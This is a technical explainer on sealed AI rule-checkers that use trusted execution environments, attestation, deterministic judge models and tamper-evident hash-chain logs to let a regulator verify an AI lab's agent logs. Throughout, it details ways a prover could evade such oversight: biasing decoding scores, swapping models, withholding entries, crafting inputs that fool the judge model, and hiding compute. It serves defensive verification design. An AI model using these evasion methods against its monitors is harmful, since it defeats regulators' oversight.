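# Sealed AI Rule-Checking with Trusted Hardware, Deterministic Models and Tamper-Evident Logs

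## What a sealed rule-checker is and what it must guarantee

A sealed rule-checker applies agreed rules to private data and reveals only an agreed type of answer, usually a yes or a no. It serves two parties who distrust each other. The prover holds the data or runs the AI system being checked. The verifier has to rely on the answer, and may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a rival state. Engineers could build such a checker from existing parts: processors that shield a running program from the machine's owner, language models that anyone can download, and logs that expose later changes. The evidence is stronger for some of these parts than for others.

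The problem behind it is that the prover will not show its data and the verifier will not accept the prover's word. In AI, both have good reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer has reason to hide, including models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, training data, and details that would help someone get around its safety measures. They also explain that an evaluator should be wary because a developer gains from presenting one version of a model for the test and selling another. In their formal statement, $P_M$ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ is the information that the evaluator needs. The two have a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, and the problem is mutual if the evaluator also has secrets that the owner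 needs to see, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer trains on them.

Sharing less information does not resolve the standoff if the other side can't trust what is shared. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of showing a driving licence at the door of a bar. The doorman needs to know only the holder's age but sees everything else on the card, and a birth date cut out of the card would not be convincing. An intermediary could see the whole card and report only the age, but then somebody would have to watch the intermediary. The parties want something closer to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing what else is in it.

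### One rule and a million actions

Suppose an AI lab runs agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands, editing files and sending messages. The lab holds a log of 1,000,000 of their actions. A regulator wants to know whether any action broke a written rule that no agent may connect to a computer outside the lab's network unless an employee has approved the connection. The log is full of unreleased code and customers' names, so the lab keeps it rather than giving it to the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers this arrangement for checks between states, with data owners storing their own logs and submitting them on request. The log goes into the sealed rule-checker, which may output only a verdict, either "no violation found" or "at least one violation found".

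An ordinary program can check half of this rule by comparing addresses. The other half requires interpreting language, such as deciding whether an employee who wrote "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" approved this connection. In a sealed rule-checker, this is done by the judge model, a language model that decides whether an action complies with a rule stated in words.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed this role for a model. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the form of the inputs and outputs. The paper's toy example is an old puzzle in which two people want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each person enters their wealth as a number, the model is prompted to answer "first" or "second", and the environment blocks any other output.

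### What each side needs to be sure of

The guarantees follow from the ways the lab could cheat. It could load a program that prints "no violation found" whatever the log contains, so the regulator needs to know that the agreed program ran. It could keep the agreed program but swap the judge model for a more lenient one, or add a line to the model's prompt. It could also edit the log before submitting it, or submit 990,000 genuine entries and withhold the 10,000 it worries about.

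Withholding entries from the checker is the hardest form of cheating to rule out. Completeness means assurance that everything relevant reached the checker and that nothing ran outside it, and the checker's own design cannot provide that assurance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates verifying any property of everything a model does as difficult, because the verifier would first have to know every time the model ran. The most promising approach it finds is to confine the model to a few monitored sites, with security that holds even against the developer's own staff. This depends more on guards and building access than on cryptography.

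The regulator must also be able to recheck the verdict later, and both sides need a record of the checker's inputs and outputs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The lab needs to know that nothing beyond the verdict leaks. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, but the answers add up if the regulator can choose a new question each time. To find a violation among one million actions, the regulator can ask whether the first 500,000 contain one, then keep halving the range. Twenty answers are enough to identify the action, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The same number of answers could also extract information unrelated to the rule. The agreement therefore has to limit the number and kind of questions as well as the form of each answer. Free-text answers would leak far more. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype of such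 a system and warn that a model's output can reveal its inputs even when the model runs in a perfectly sealed box.

Trask and colleagues add a requirement that engineers easily forget. They call it flow governance, and it concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. If the lab can revise the prompt by itself next spring, the regulator has no assurance after that.

### Hashes, signatures and weights

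A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data, with the same length whether the input is one word or a log of a million actions. It is useful because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash, according to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If one character of the log changes, its hash no longer matches the original.

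A signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature on data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature*, the signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has changed them, and it stops the signer from later denying having signed. It does not keep the data confidential.

A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing them. If the lab publishes the hash of its log on Monday and submits the log on Friday, the checker can recompute the hash to see whether the lab edited the log in between, but this doesn't show whether the log was accurate on Monday. If an outsider could guess the data, such as a single yes or no, the lab has to mix in a random number before hashing. Otherwise, the outsider could hash both possibilities and compare them with the published value.

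A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running the model on an input. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Weights are stored as a file, so two parties can compare hashes to check in seconds whether they mean the same model.

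### Which part does what

| Guarantee | Building block | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed program ran | Trusted execution environment with attestation | Trust in the chip's maker; flaws in the program |
| It used the agreed model and prompt | Attestation that covers hashes of both | How well that model judges |
| The inputs are authentic | Signatures and commitments from the time of each action | Entries that were false from the start |
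| The inputs are complete | None alone; control over the machines that run the agents | Actions that never reached the log |
| The verifier can check the result again | Deterministic inference with re-execution, or a zero-knowledge proof | A mistake that comes out the same every time |
| Nobody can alter the record unnoticed | Tamper-evident log | Loss of the whole record; a log that nobody inspects |
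| Nothing beyond the verdict leaks | Trusted execution environment and a fixed output format | Side channels, meaning leaks through timing, memory access or power use |

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what code it loaded. Tamper-evident logs are chains or trees of hashes, and the best-known form is the Merkle tree. Deterministic inference means that the same input always yields bit-for-bit the same output. This requires, among other things, batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the machine processes alongside it. Re-execution then means running the recorded computation again and comparing the results. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything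 else about its private inputs.

Cryptography can compute on hidden data without special chips, but it is slow. Duddu and He put the reported overhead of running a language model under cryptographic protection at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or a piece of one). At 100 seconds per token and a one-token answer for each action, checking the lab's log would take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years, on one machine.

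None of these parts makes the judgement correct. Suppose the judge model wrongly flags one innocent action in a million, and its errors are independent. On a log of 1,000,000 innocent actions, the chance of at least one false flag is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. The box would then report a violation that never happened, even with a valid attestation and an intact log. A deterministic model would give the same wrong answer at every re-check. A workable agreement therefore needs a procedure for disputed flags, and the verdict on a long log may have to depend on whether the number of flags exceeds a threshold.

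Better engineering will not remove this gap entirely. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptography's, partly because human language is too imprecise to map every task onto an exact mathematical function. The word "approved" in the regulator's rule is an example of this imprecision.

### Why the judge model sits inside the box

The lab and the regulator could instead send each action to a commercial model over the internet. That would show the log to a third party, which may be reason enough to refuse. The provider could also change the model without notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise one model and secretly run another, perhaps to save money. The customer sees only the text that comes back, and a provider that expects a test can use the advertised model for the test questions it recognises,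 or mix answers from both models to make the substitution harder to detect.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the mixed case, in which the provider answers each request with a substitute model with probability $\rho$. Small values of $\rho$ are hard to detect. At 1%, a substitute would judge about 10,000 of the lab's million actions. The paper's standard for a usable test allows it to flag an honest provider up to one time in ten, which is a high rate of false accusations for a regulator. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, to compute how likely that model was to write the returned text. An auditor who has the weights and a machine to run them on could have run the judge model locally.

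A local model with known weights also has a theoretical advantage. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that depend on an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but cannot look into, such as a physician, a laboratory test or a remote model. They prove that no general method can convince a verifier of a claim of this kind while keeping the underlying data hidden. This becomes possible if the oracle signs each answer, but then everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. Running a local model with known weights is an ordinary computation, and earlier work had already shown how to prove claims about ordinary computations while keeping the data hidden.

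Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model inside a TEE practically has to be open-weight, since the parties cannot fully attest something that one of them may not inspect. They also point out that open weights let an adversary prepare misleading inputs offline. The lab in the example can run the same model with the same prompt on its own machines and reword its approval notes until the judge model accepts them. A closed model would make that harder, but the regulator would then be relying on a judge that it cannot examine. For a checker that both sides must trust, an open model seems the better choice, provided that somebody tests it against inputs prepared this way.

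### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident

Vendors and even careful writers use these words loosely. A tamper-proof device would be one that nobody could open or alter. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011) notes that marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build such devices regard it as an aspiration. The word still appears in serious guidance. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the American research institute RAND, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves (a common name for TEEs) are "tamper-proof against physical access", citing only the company's homepage.

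A device is tamper-resistant if interfering with it takes time, skill and money. A sealed rule-checker needs this property because it may well stand in the prover's own building. Anderson notes in *Security Engineering* that if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, an attacker can simply change its software.

Tamper-evident means that interference leaves a trace. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, insists that this differs from preventing interference, since a seal is often easy to break but hard to repair, and one that nobody could break would record nothing. Tamper-evident logs work the same way. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider the case where the log's keeper is the party under suspicion. They think it impractical to stop the keeper from destroying or altering records, so they aim to make sure that others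 find out.

Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident in any useful sense unless someone audits it. They also accept that a malicious participant can enter garbage, which the log will then preserve. Inspections can also miss tampering. Johnston's team had a student open food and drug packages with simple tools, then asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out the opened ones. The experts did no better than chance. Comparing two hashes is far more reliable than inspecting packaging by eye, but somebody still has to obtain both hashes and compare them.

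### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A specification records what a manufacturer or standards body intends. A mathematical proof settles its question permanently, provided its assumptions hold. The positive result of Chiesa and colleagues assumes an honest signer and hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Measurements, such as speeds or how often a model repeats its output exactly, apply to the hardware and software tested and may change with the next version of either.

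Prototypes show that the parts can work together, but they provide less evidence about security against determined opponents. Duddu and He's prototype does face adversarial queries, but it leaves side-channel attacks on the hardware out of scope. In attack research, one successful break refutes a security claim, while a year without one is little evidence that the claim is true. A commercial service shows that operators can keep the technology running, which is a much easier test than resisting a hostile state with physical access to the chip. Design studies for use between states examine what a treaty would require of each part, and their conclusions are only as reliable as the measurements and attacks they take into account.

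## Trusted execution environments: what the chip attests and what it leaves out

A TEE should let the regulator confirm which program produced the verdict, even if the lab owns the computer that ran it. The argument for TEEs starts with specifications and protocol analysis, which show what follows if the hardware works as its maker describes.

### Keeping the machine's owner out

On an ordinary server, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how the processor maker AMD removes that power. A small security processor on the chip generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. Data are readable inside the processor package, but the memory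 controller encrypts them on their way to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only ciphertext.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from moving ciphertext. The hypervisor could save the encrypted page of memory that holds the rule text, wait until the regulator tightens the rule, and put the old page back. The checker would decrypt the page without an error and apply the old rule. AMD's earlier designs had no defence against this. SEV-SNP keeps a table with one entry for each 4-kilobyte page, which records the page's owner and the address where it belongs. The hypervisor cannot write to a page that belongs to the virtual machine unless it first reassigns the page, which clears a mark in the table. The virtual machine's next access to the page then raises an exception, and the virtual machine should shut down.

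If the checker is in the lab's building, the lab can switch it off when it expects an unwelcome verdict, because SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability. The agreement should treat a missing verdict as a failed check. SEV-SNP's design also assumes that the host will not physically attack the hardware, for instance by attaching a probe to the memory bus, and researchers have shown that such attacks work. That assumption may be reasonable for a customer renting a server from a large cloud company, but here it would mean trusting the lab, which is the party under suspicion.

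### Measured boot

The regulator also has to find out what is inside the box that nobody can look into. Computers start in stages, with each piece of software loading the next. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each piece before running it and folds the hash $m$ into a register $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

$H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

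Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads firmware with hash $f$, then an operating system kernel with hash $k$. The register ends at $H(H(0\,\|\,f)\,\|\,k)$. If the lab loads an altered kernel, the register ends at some other value $R'$. To hide the change, the lab would need to load one more piece whose hash $m^*$ satisfies $H(R'\,\|\,m^*) = H(H(0\,\|\,f)\,\|\,k)$, but finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible. Loading the right pieces in the wrong order also changes the final value.

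AMD's security processor applies the same idea to the virtual machine's starting memory, page by page. Each step hashes together the running value, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The final value normally covers the firmware, the kernel, a small starting file system, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover anything the virtual machine later reads from a disk or downloads, which for a rule-checker could include the judge model, the prompt and the rule.

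### From a fused key to a signed report

A hash proves little unless the chip signs it, because the lab could simply send the expected value. During manufacturing, AMD fuses secrets into each chip, and the security processor derives a signing key from those secrets and the firmware versions. The chip's key therefore changes after a firmware update, and someone who learns the key for one version cannot calculate the key for another.

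The regulator can trace the signature back to AMD. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key, which signs the report. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake during a download.

This makes AMD the root of trust. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify such keys could produce valid reports for any measurement without owning a chip. Researchers have also extracted the secret behind these keys from one older generation of AMD processors.

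The report is about 1 kilobyte long. Besides the measurement, it contains firmware versions, security settings and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The regulator uses those bytes to check that the report is new. It sends the checker a nonce, a random number used only once, and the checker puts the nonce in those bytes when it requests a report. An older report would not contain that number.

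The same 64 bytes should tie the report to the connection over which the regulator receives it. That connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and identifies the server. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that without this tie, a client can check a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation without noticing that they belong to two different machines. An attacker's server between the client and the genuine service can then read each request and pass it on, and the client still gets the answer it expects. The lab could use such a server to read any secret test cases the regulator sends to the checker, or to change the verdict on its way back.

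To prevent this, the checker creates the key pair for the connection inside the TEE. It can then put $H(\text{nonce}\,\|\,pk)$, where $pk$ is the public key, into the 64 bytes. The regulator recomputes the hash and accepts the connection only if the two hashes match. The regulator still doesn't know where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation for confidential virtual machines certifies what code is running but provides no evidence that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

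### What the verifier has to compare

A valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine hardware. A genuine chip will also sign a report for a program that prints "no violation found" whatever the log contains. To link the signature to the agreed checker, the regulator has to compare the measurement in the report with the value expected for that checker.

Asad and colleagues list several other fields to check. Debugging mode must be off, the firmware must be recent enough to include fixes for known flaws, and the 64 bytes must match. The regulator should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. If the regulator skips the firmware check, the lab can run an old version with a published vulnerability and still present a report with a correct signature and the expected measurement.

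The lab and the regulator can each calculate the expected value from the firmware, the kernel and the other components, using a public tool. Both must be able to build exactly the same bytes from the source code, since a different timestamp inside a single program file changes the hash. If the regulator instead accepts the lab's value, the comparison shows only that the lab ran what it said it would run.

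### Releasing keys and sealing data

So far, attestation detects a wrong program but does not keep data away from it. Suppose the regulator hosts the checker and the lab sends its log there in encrypted form. The lab should release the decryption key only to the agreed software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how to arrange this:

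1. The checker creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation that contains the public key.
2. The lab's key server verifies the attestation and compares the measurement with the approved value.
3. The server encrypts the log's decryption key with the checker's public key and sends it over.
4. The checker recovers the decryption key with its temporary private key, which never leaves the TEE.

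A modified checker receives the encrypted file but not the key to decrypt it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) applies this method to a whole disk, which stays encrypted if attestation fails at start-up.

The weak point then becomes the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a cloud provider's key service holds the key, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the data without any TEE. The owner can avoid this by running its own key server, but must then write the code that validates attestations, which is easy to get wrong. For a check between parties that distrust each other, it seems best for each side to run a key server for its own secrets, with the lab holding the key to the log and the regulator holding the key to any secret test cases.

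Sealed storage protects data that the checker must keep when it restarts. The TEE derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the running software. The same software on the same chip gets the same key after a restart, but an altered checker gets a different key and cannot decrypt the data. A virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers, can provide similar protection inside a confidential virtual machine. A legitimate update also changes the measurement, so the old version must transfer its data to the new one before the parties retire the old version.

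Sealing does not show whether a file is the latest version. If the agreement allows the regulator ten questions, the checker could use a sealed file to store a count of the questions asked. A regulator who hosts the machine could copy the file on Monday, ask ten questions, restore Monday's copy and ask ten more. The old file still decrypts because the same software sealed it on the same chip. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one action out of a million, so the count needs to be stored somewhere the machine's operator cannot reset it.

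### One process or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early kind of TEE, protect a single running program, or process. The operating system stays outside and can't read the program's memory. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Asad and colleagues say that the other designs differ from SEV-SNP mainly in naming and firmware interface details.

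| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware isolates | One process | A whole virtual machine |
| Software inside the boundary | The program and its libraries | Firmware, kernel, drivers and programs |
| Adapting existing software | Early versions needed purpose-built programs and had little memory | Most programs run unchanged |
| Main difficulty for a verifier | Exchanges with an untrusted operating system | A large amount of code to examine |

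A small program in an SGX enclave is easier for a verifier to examine than a whole operating system. The trusted computing base of a confidential virtual machine includes the kernel, and a flaw there can expose everything running on it. AMD reduces this risk with four privilege levels inside the virtual machine. A small module at the highest level can hold keys that a compromised kernel cannot read.

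The choice is fairly easy for the judge model, because a large language model needs graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a useful speed, and NVIDIA's protection for GPUs works only together with a confidential virtual machine. The designers can still remove much of what an ordinary operating system contains. Gloria Z recommends an image containing only the kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no command shell or package manager that could change the system later.

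### Extending the boundary to a GPU

A GPU is a separate device, so the log and the model have to reach it over a connection that the machine's owner could tap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to this problem.

The first uses an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In one version, only the accelerator holds the decryption key, so the main processor passes along data it cannot read. The other version needs a second TEE, on the main processor, which decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator before sending it across.

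The other approach attaches an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE and blocks all other software from using it. Data crosses the connection between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the approach is not completely secure. It would be a poor choice for a checker in the lab's building, since the lab can reach the connection with its own equipment.

NVIDIA has built the version with two TEEs. It publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a data-centre GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). The GPU has a fused identity key and derives an attestation key from its secret and its firmware measurements. A chain of five certificates leads back to NVIDIA. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records, which a program inside the confidential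 virtual machine compares with reference values from an NVIDIA service.

The regulator can't derive those reference values from source code because most of the firmware is closed. So NVIDIA supplies the GPU, its signature and its list of acceptable measurements.

After attestation, the GPU and the confidential virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, using keys derived from a shared secret. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so one side places encrypted data in a shared buffer and the other retrieves and decrypts it. A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned the whole register space, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, whose purpose NVIDIA has not documented.

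Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of commands but leaves information about the command queue unencrypted. An attacker on the host can see which commands are active, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the queue's pointers. Larger memory transfers also took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. The model's weights and the user's data travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source platform for GPU programs. The team could not assess this path, and marked its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. This gap is important for the checker because the lab's log would take the same path.

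The processor and the GPU each sign a report, and the verifier needs to know that the two reports belong together. Otherwise, the lab could show a report from a genuine H100 while the checker used a different GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* puts the GPU's report into the free field of the Intel TDX report, so that the processor's signature covers both. If the GPU's report is too long for the field, a hash of it works too.

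### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a server with an Intel processor and eight B200s, the generation after the H100. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they were careful to run each test with and without protection on the same machine and disks.

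Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while standard software without special settings lost 30 to 40%. Much of the difference came from how the software submits work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 submissions slowed from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled the whole step into one submission, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a consistent pattern on an NVIDIA H200, where the penalty shrank as the machine processed more requests together and as inputs grew longer.

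NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of an unprotected system's performance. In its results for a 397-billion-parameter model on newer B300 GPUs, the loss ranges from 1.0% to 7.5%. NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, so operators who normally use that option may lose more.

A rule-checker may do worse than these averages. It reads a long log entry and writes a one-word answer, and Asad and Grunseid name short outputs after long inputs as one cause of the 30 to 40% losses. The slowdown occurs when several GPUs exchange encrypted data while reading the input. If the judge model checked 20 actions per second without protection, it would finish the lab's 1,000,000 actions in about 14 hours. A 40% loss of throughput would stretch this to about 23 hours. That delay would matter little for an occasional inspection, but it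 would matter more if the checker had to keep up with the agents as they work.

Support for several GPUs improved within a year. On the H100 and H200, a confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs only in a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the B200 for use with a single GPU only. More recent entries in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list it for several, and NVIDIA has since added the B300. Both now support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs.

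The checker may need only one GPU. Asad and Grunseid ran a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 and measured an overhead below 1% with adapted software. If a model of that size checks rules accurately enough, using one GPU avoids both the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic and the risk of leaving it unencrypted.

### Everything that shapes the verdict has to be in the hash

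The measurement must cover every component that can influence the result. This principle is called measurement completeness, and Gloria Z suggests that gaps in coverage may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. An adversary who finds a gap does not have to break the hash function or the chip. For the lab's checker, the list is longer than it first appears:

| What the parties must hash | What the lab could do if they left it out |
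|---|---|
| Weights | Load a version of the judge model trained to be lenient |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Make the model misread words such as "external" |
| Prompt | Add "when in doubt, assume approval" |
| Rule text | Use last month's version |
| Decoding settings, which govern how scores become words | Make the word "violation" harder to produce |
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | Cut long entries short before the model reads them |

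Suppose the parties hash everything except the decoding settings. The judge model must answer either "violation" or "compliant". It gives each word a score, $z_v$ and $z_c$, and the engine outputs the word with the higher score. If these are the only two options, the model's probability for "violation" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_v-z_c)}}$$

and the engine flags an action whenever $p$ is above 50%.

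Many inference engines let the operator add a fixed number to a word's score. The lab sets this number to −5 for "violation" in a settings file that the engine reads after the virtual machine has started. The engine now flags an action only if $z_v - z_c$ is greater than 5, so $p$ must be above 99.3%. If the model assigns a 95% probability that an action is a violation, the engine still labels it "compliant".

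The weights, tokenizer, prompt, rule text and engine are unchanged, and so is the launch measurement. The chip signs a report containing the regulator's fresh nonce, and every check succeeds. The checker still flags the most obvious violations, so a few simple test cases might not expose the trick.

The parties can close this gap with a manifest, a file that lists the hash of every item in the table. They put the manifest's hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. A small start-up program, also part of the measurement, compares each file with the manifest and starts the engine only if they all match. The engine must ignore settings from any other source, including environment variables (values that an operating system passes to a program) and options in individual requests. Gloria Z describes a similar arrangement at Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI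 services, where the start-up program also obtains attestations from attached GPUs.

A hash of a model's weights may not fully identify the model. If the parties hash only the sequence of weights, perhaps because the developer wants to keep the architecture secret, the numbers 1 to 6 could form a table with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns. Both tables have the same hash but produce different calculations. The engine might also compress the weights after the start-up program has hashed them, in which case the model giving the verdicts differs slightly from the one that was hashed. The manifest should therefore include the shape and order of the weights and the compression settings.

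### Why a launch measurement does not establish later behaviour

Even a complete measurement describes the checker only as it was at launch. The nonce proves that the report is new, but if the virtual machine has been running for three months, the measurement in the report is three months old.

The checker can be compromised after launch. It has to read the whole log, which consists of text written by the lab's agents and employees. If the program that reads the entries has a bug, a specially crafted entry could let an attacker take control and replace the judge model in memory. The next attestation would still show the original launch measurement with a valid signature. An attacker who gets in before the checker requests its report could also put their own key in the 64 free bytes, and the regulator would then open an encrypted connection to the attacker.

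TDX provides runtime registers that software can extend after launch, so the checker can record each new file it loads. This helps only a little, because the running software decides what to record, and an attacker who controls it can leave things out. Giving the checker fewer ways to change is more useful. The virtual machine can mount its files as read-only and check each block against a known hash as it reads it. The operator can also restart the checker from a clean state before each inspection, so that a malicious entry in one log cannot affect the verdict on the next. None of this protects against an approval note worded to mislead the judge model, because the agreed software is still running as the parties intended.

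An attestation also covers only one virtual machine. The lab can run the approved checker in one and unmonitored agents in another on the same computer, and the checker's virtual machine cannot detect the other. Gloria Z illustrates how much computation this could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, 1% of the capacity is $10^{17}$ operations per second. At that rate, undeclared work would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 116 days, and every declared virtual machine could pass attestation during that time.

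## Tamper-evident logs: what hash chains and Merkle trees prove

Attestation can show the regulator which program read the log, but the log may have sat on the lab's own disks for months before that. A tamper-evident log lets someone who holds one short value from it detect later changes or deletions. Mathematical proofs show that such logs work, assuming that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or forge a digital signature.

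### A chain of four entries

The simplest design is a hash chain, which works much like the register in a measured boot. Each new value hashes together the previous value, the entry's number and the entry itself:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

Suppose the lab's log has four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$, and $e_2$ records an agent opening a connection that nobody approved. The lab could reword that entry as $e_2^*$ or delete it and renumber the rest:

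| Step | Original log | Entry 2 reworded | Entry 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_1 = H(c_0 \Vert 1 \Vert e_1)$ | $c_1$ | $c_1$ |
| 2 | $c_2 = H(c_1 \Vert 2 \Vert e_2)$ | $c_2' = H(c_1 \Vert 2 \Vert e_2^*)$ | $c_2'' = H(c_1 \Vert 2 \Vert e_3)$ |
| 3 | $c_3 = H(c_2 \Vert 3 \Vert e_3)$ | $c_3' = H(c_2' \Vert 3 \Vert e_3)$ | $c_3'' = H(c_2'' \Vert 3 \Vert e_4)$ |
| 4 | $c_4 = H(c_3 \Vert 4 \Vert e_4)$ | $c_4' = H(c_3' \Vert 4 \Vert e_4)$ | (no fourth entry) |

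After the rewording, $c_2'$ must differ from $c_2$, because otherwise the lab would have found two inputs with the same hash. This changes the input to step 3, so $c_3'$ differs from $c_3$ for the same reason, and $c_4'$ differs from $c_4$. After the deletion, the log ends at $c_3''$, which could equal $c_4$ only if an input containing the number 3 had the same hash as one containing the number 4. The argument works for a log of any length, provided that the number has a fixed length in bytes, so that nobody can shift the boundary between the number and the entry.

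None of this helps if the lab holds the only copy of $c_4$, because the lab can change an entry, recompute every later value within seconds, and present a chain with no visible break. To detect the change, someone outside the lab must already have the last value.

### Who keeps the last hash

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that certifies when a document existed. The client sends only the document's hash. The service replies with a signed certificate that contains the hash, the time, a sequence number, and information from the previous certificate. It later tells the client who made the next request.

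A dishonest service cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include hashes that other clients have not yet sent. It also cannot backdate a document to last month, because other clients already hold that month's certificates. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, and then the one after that. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

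*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing a daily hash in a newspaper, so that copies would end up in libraries and nobody could change them all. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber holding the New York Times with the current hash circled.

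For businesses, Haber and Stornetta proposed adding the hash of every document to a daily log and time-stamping the log each evening. They reasoned that a company usually does not know on the day which documents will later be incriminating. This argument is weaker for the AI lab, because the lab can run the same open-weight judge model on its entries each afternoon and learn which ones the checker would flag. If the latest hash leaves the building only once a day, the lab has up to a day to rewrite those entries without detection, so sending one every few minutes would be better.

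A record may also have to outlast its hash function. If someone learns how to find two inputs with the same hash, every certificate based on that function becomes doubtful. The old material therefore has to be time-stamped again with a stronger function before the old one fails. The new time-stamp has to cover the document and the certificate together, as Bayer and colleagues showed a year after Haber and Stornetta had suggested that renewing the certificate would be enough. The certificate contains only the document's hash, so if it alone were renewed, an attacker who can find a second document with that hash could attach the renewed certificate to it. The lab would thus have to hash its entire log again, and a sealed checker could compute the old and new values in one pass to confirm that both cover the same entries.

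### From a chain to a tree

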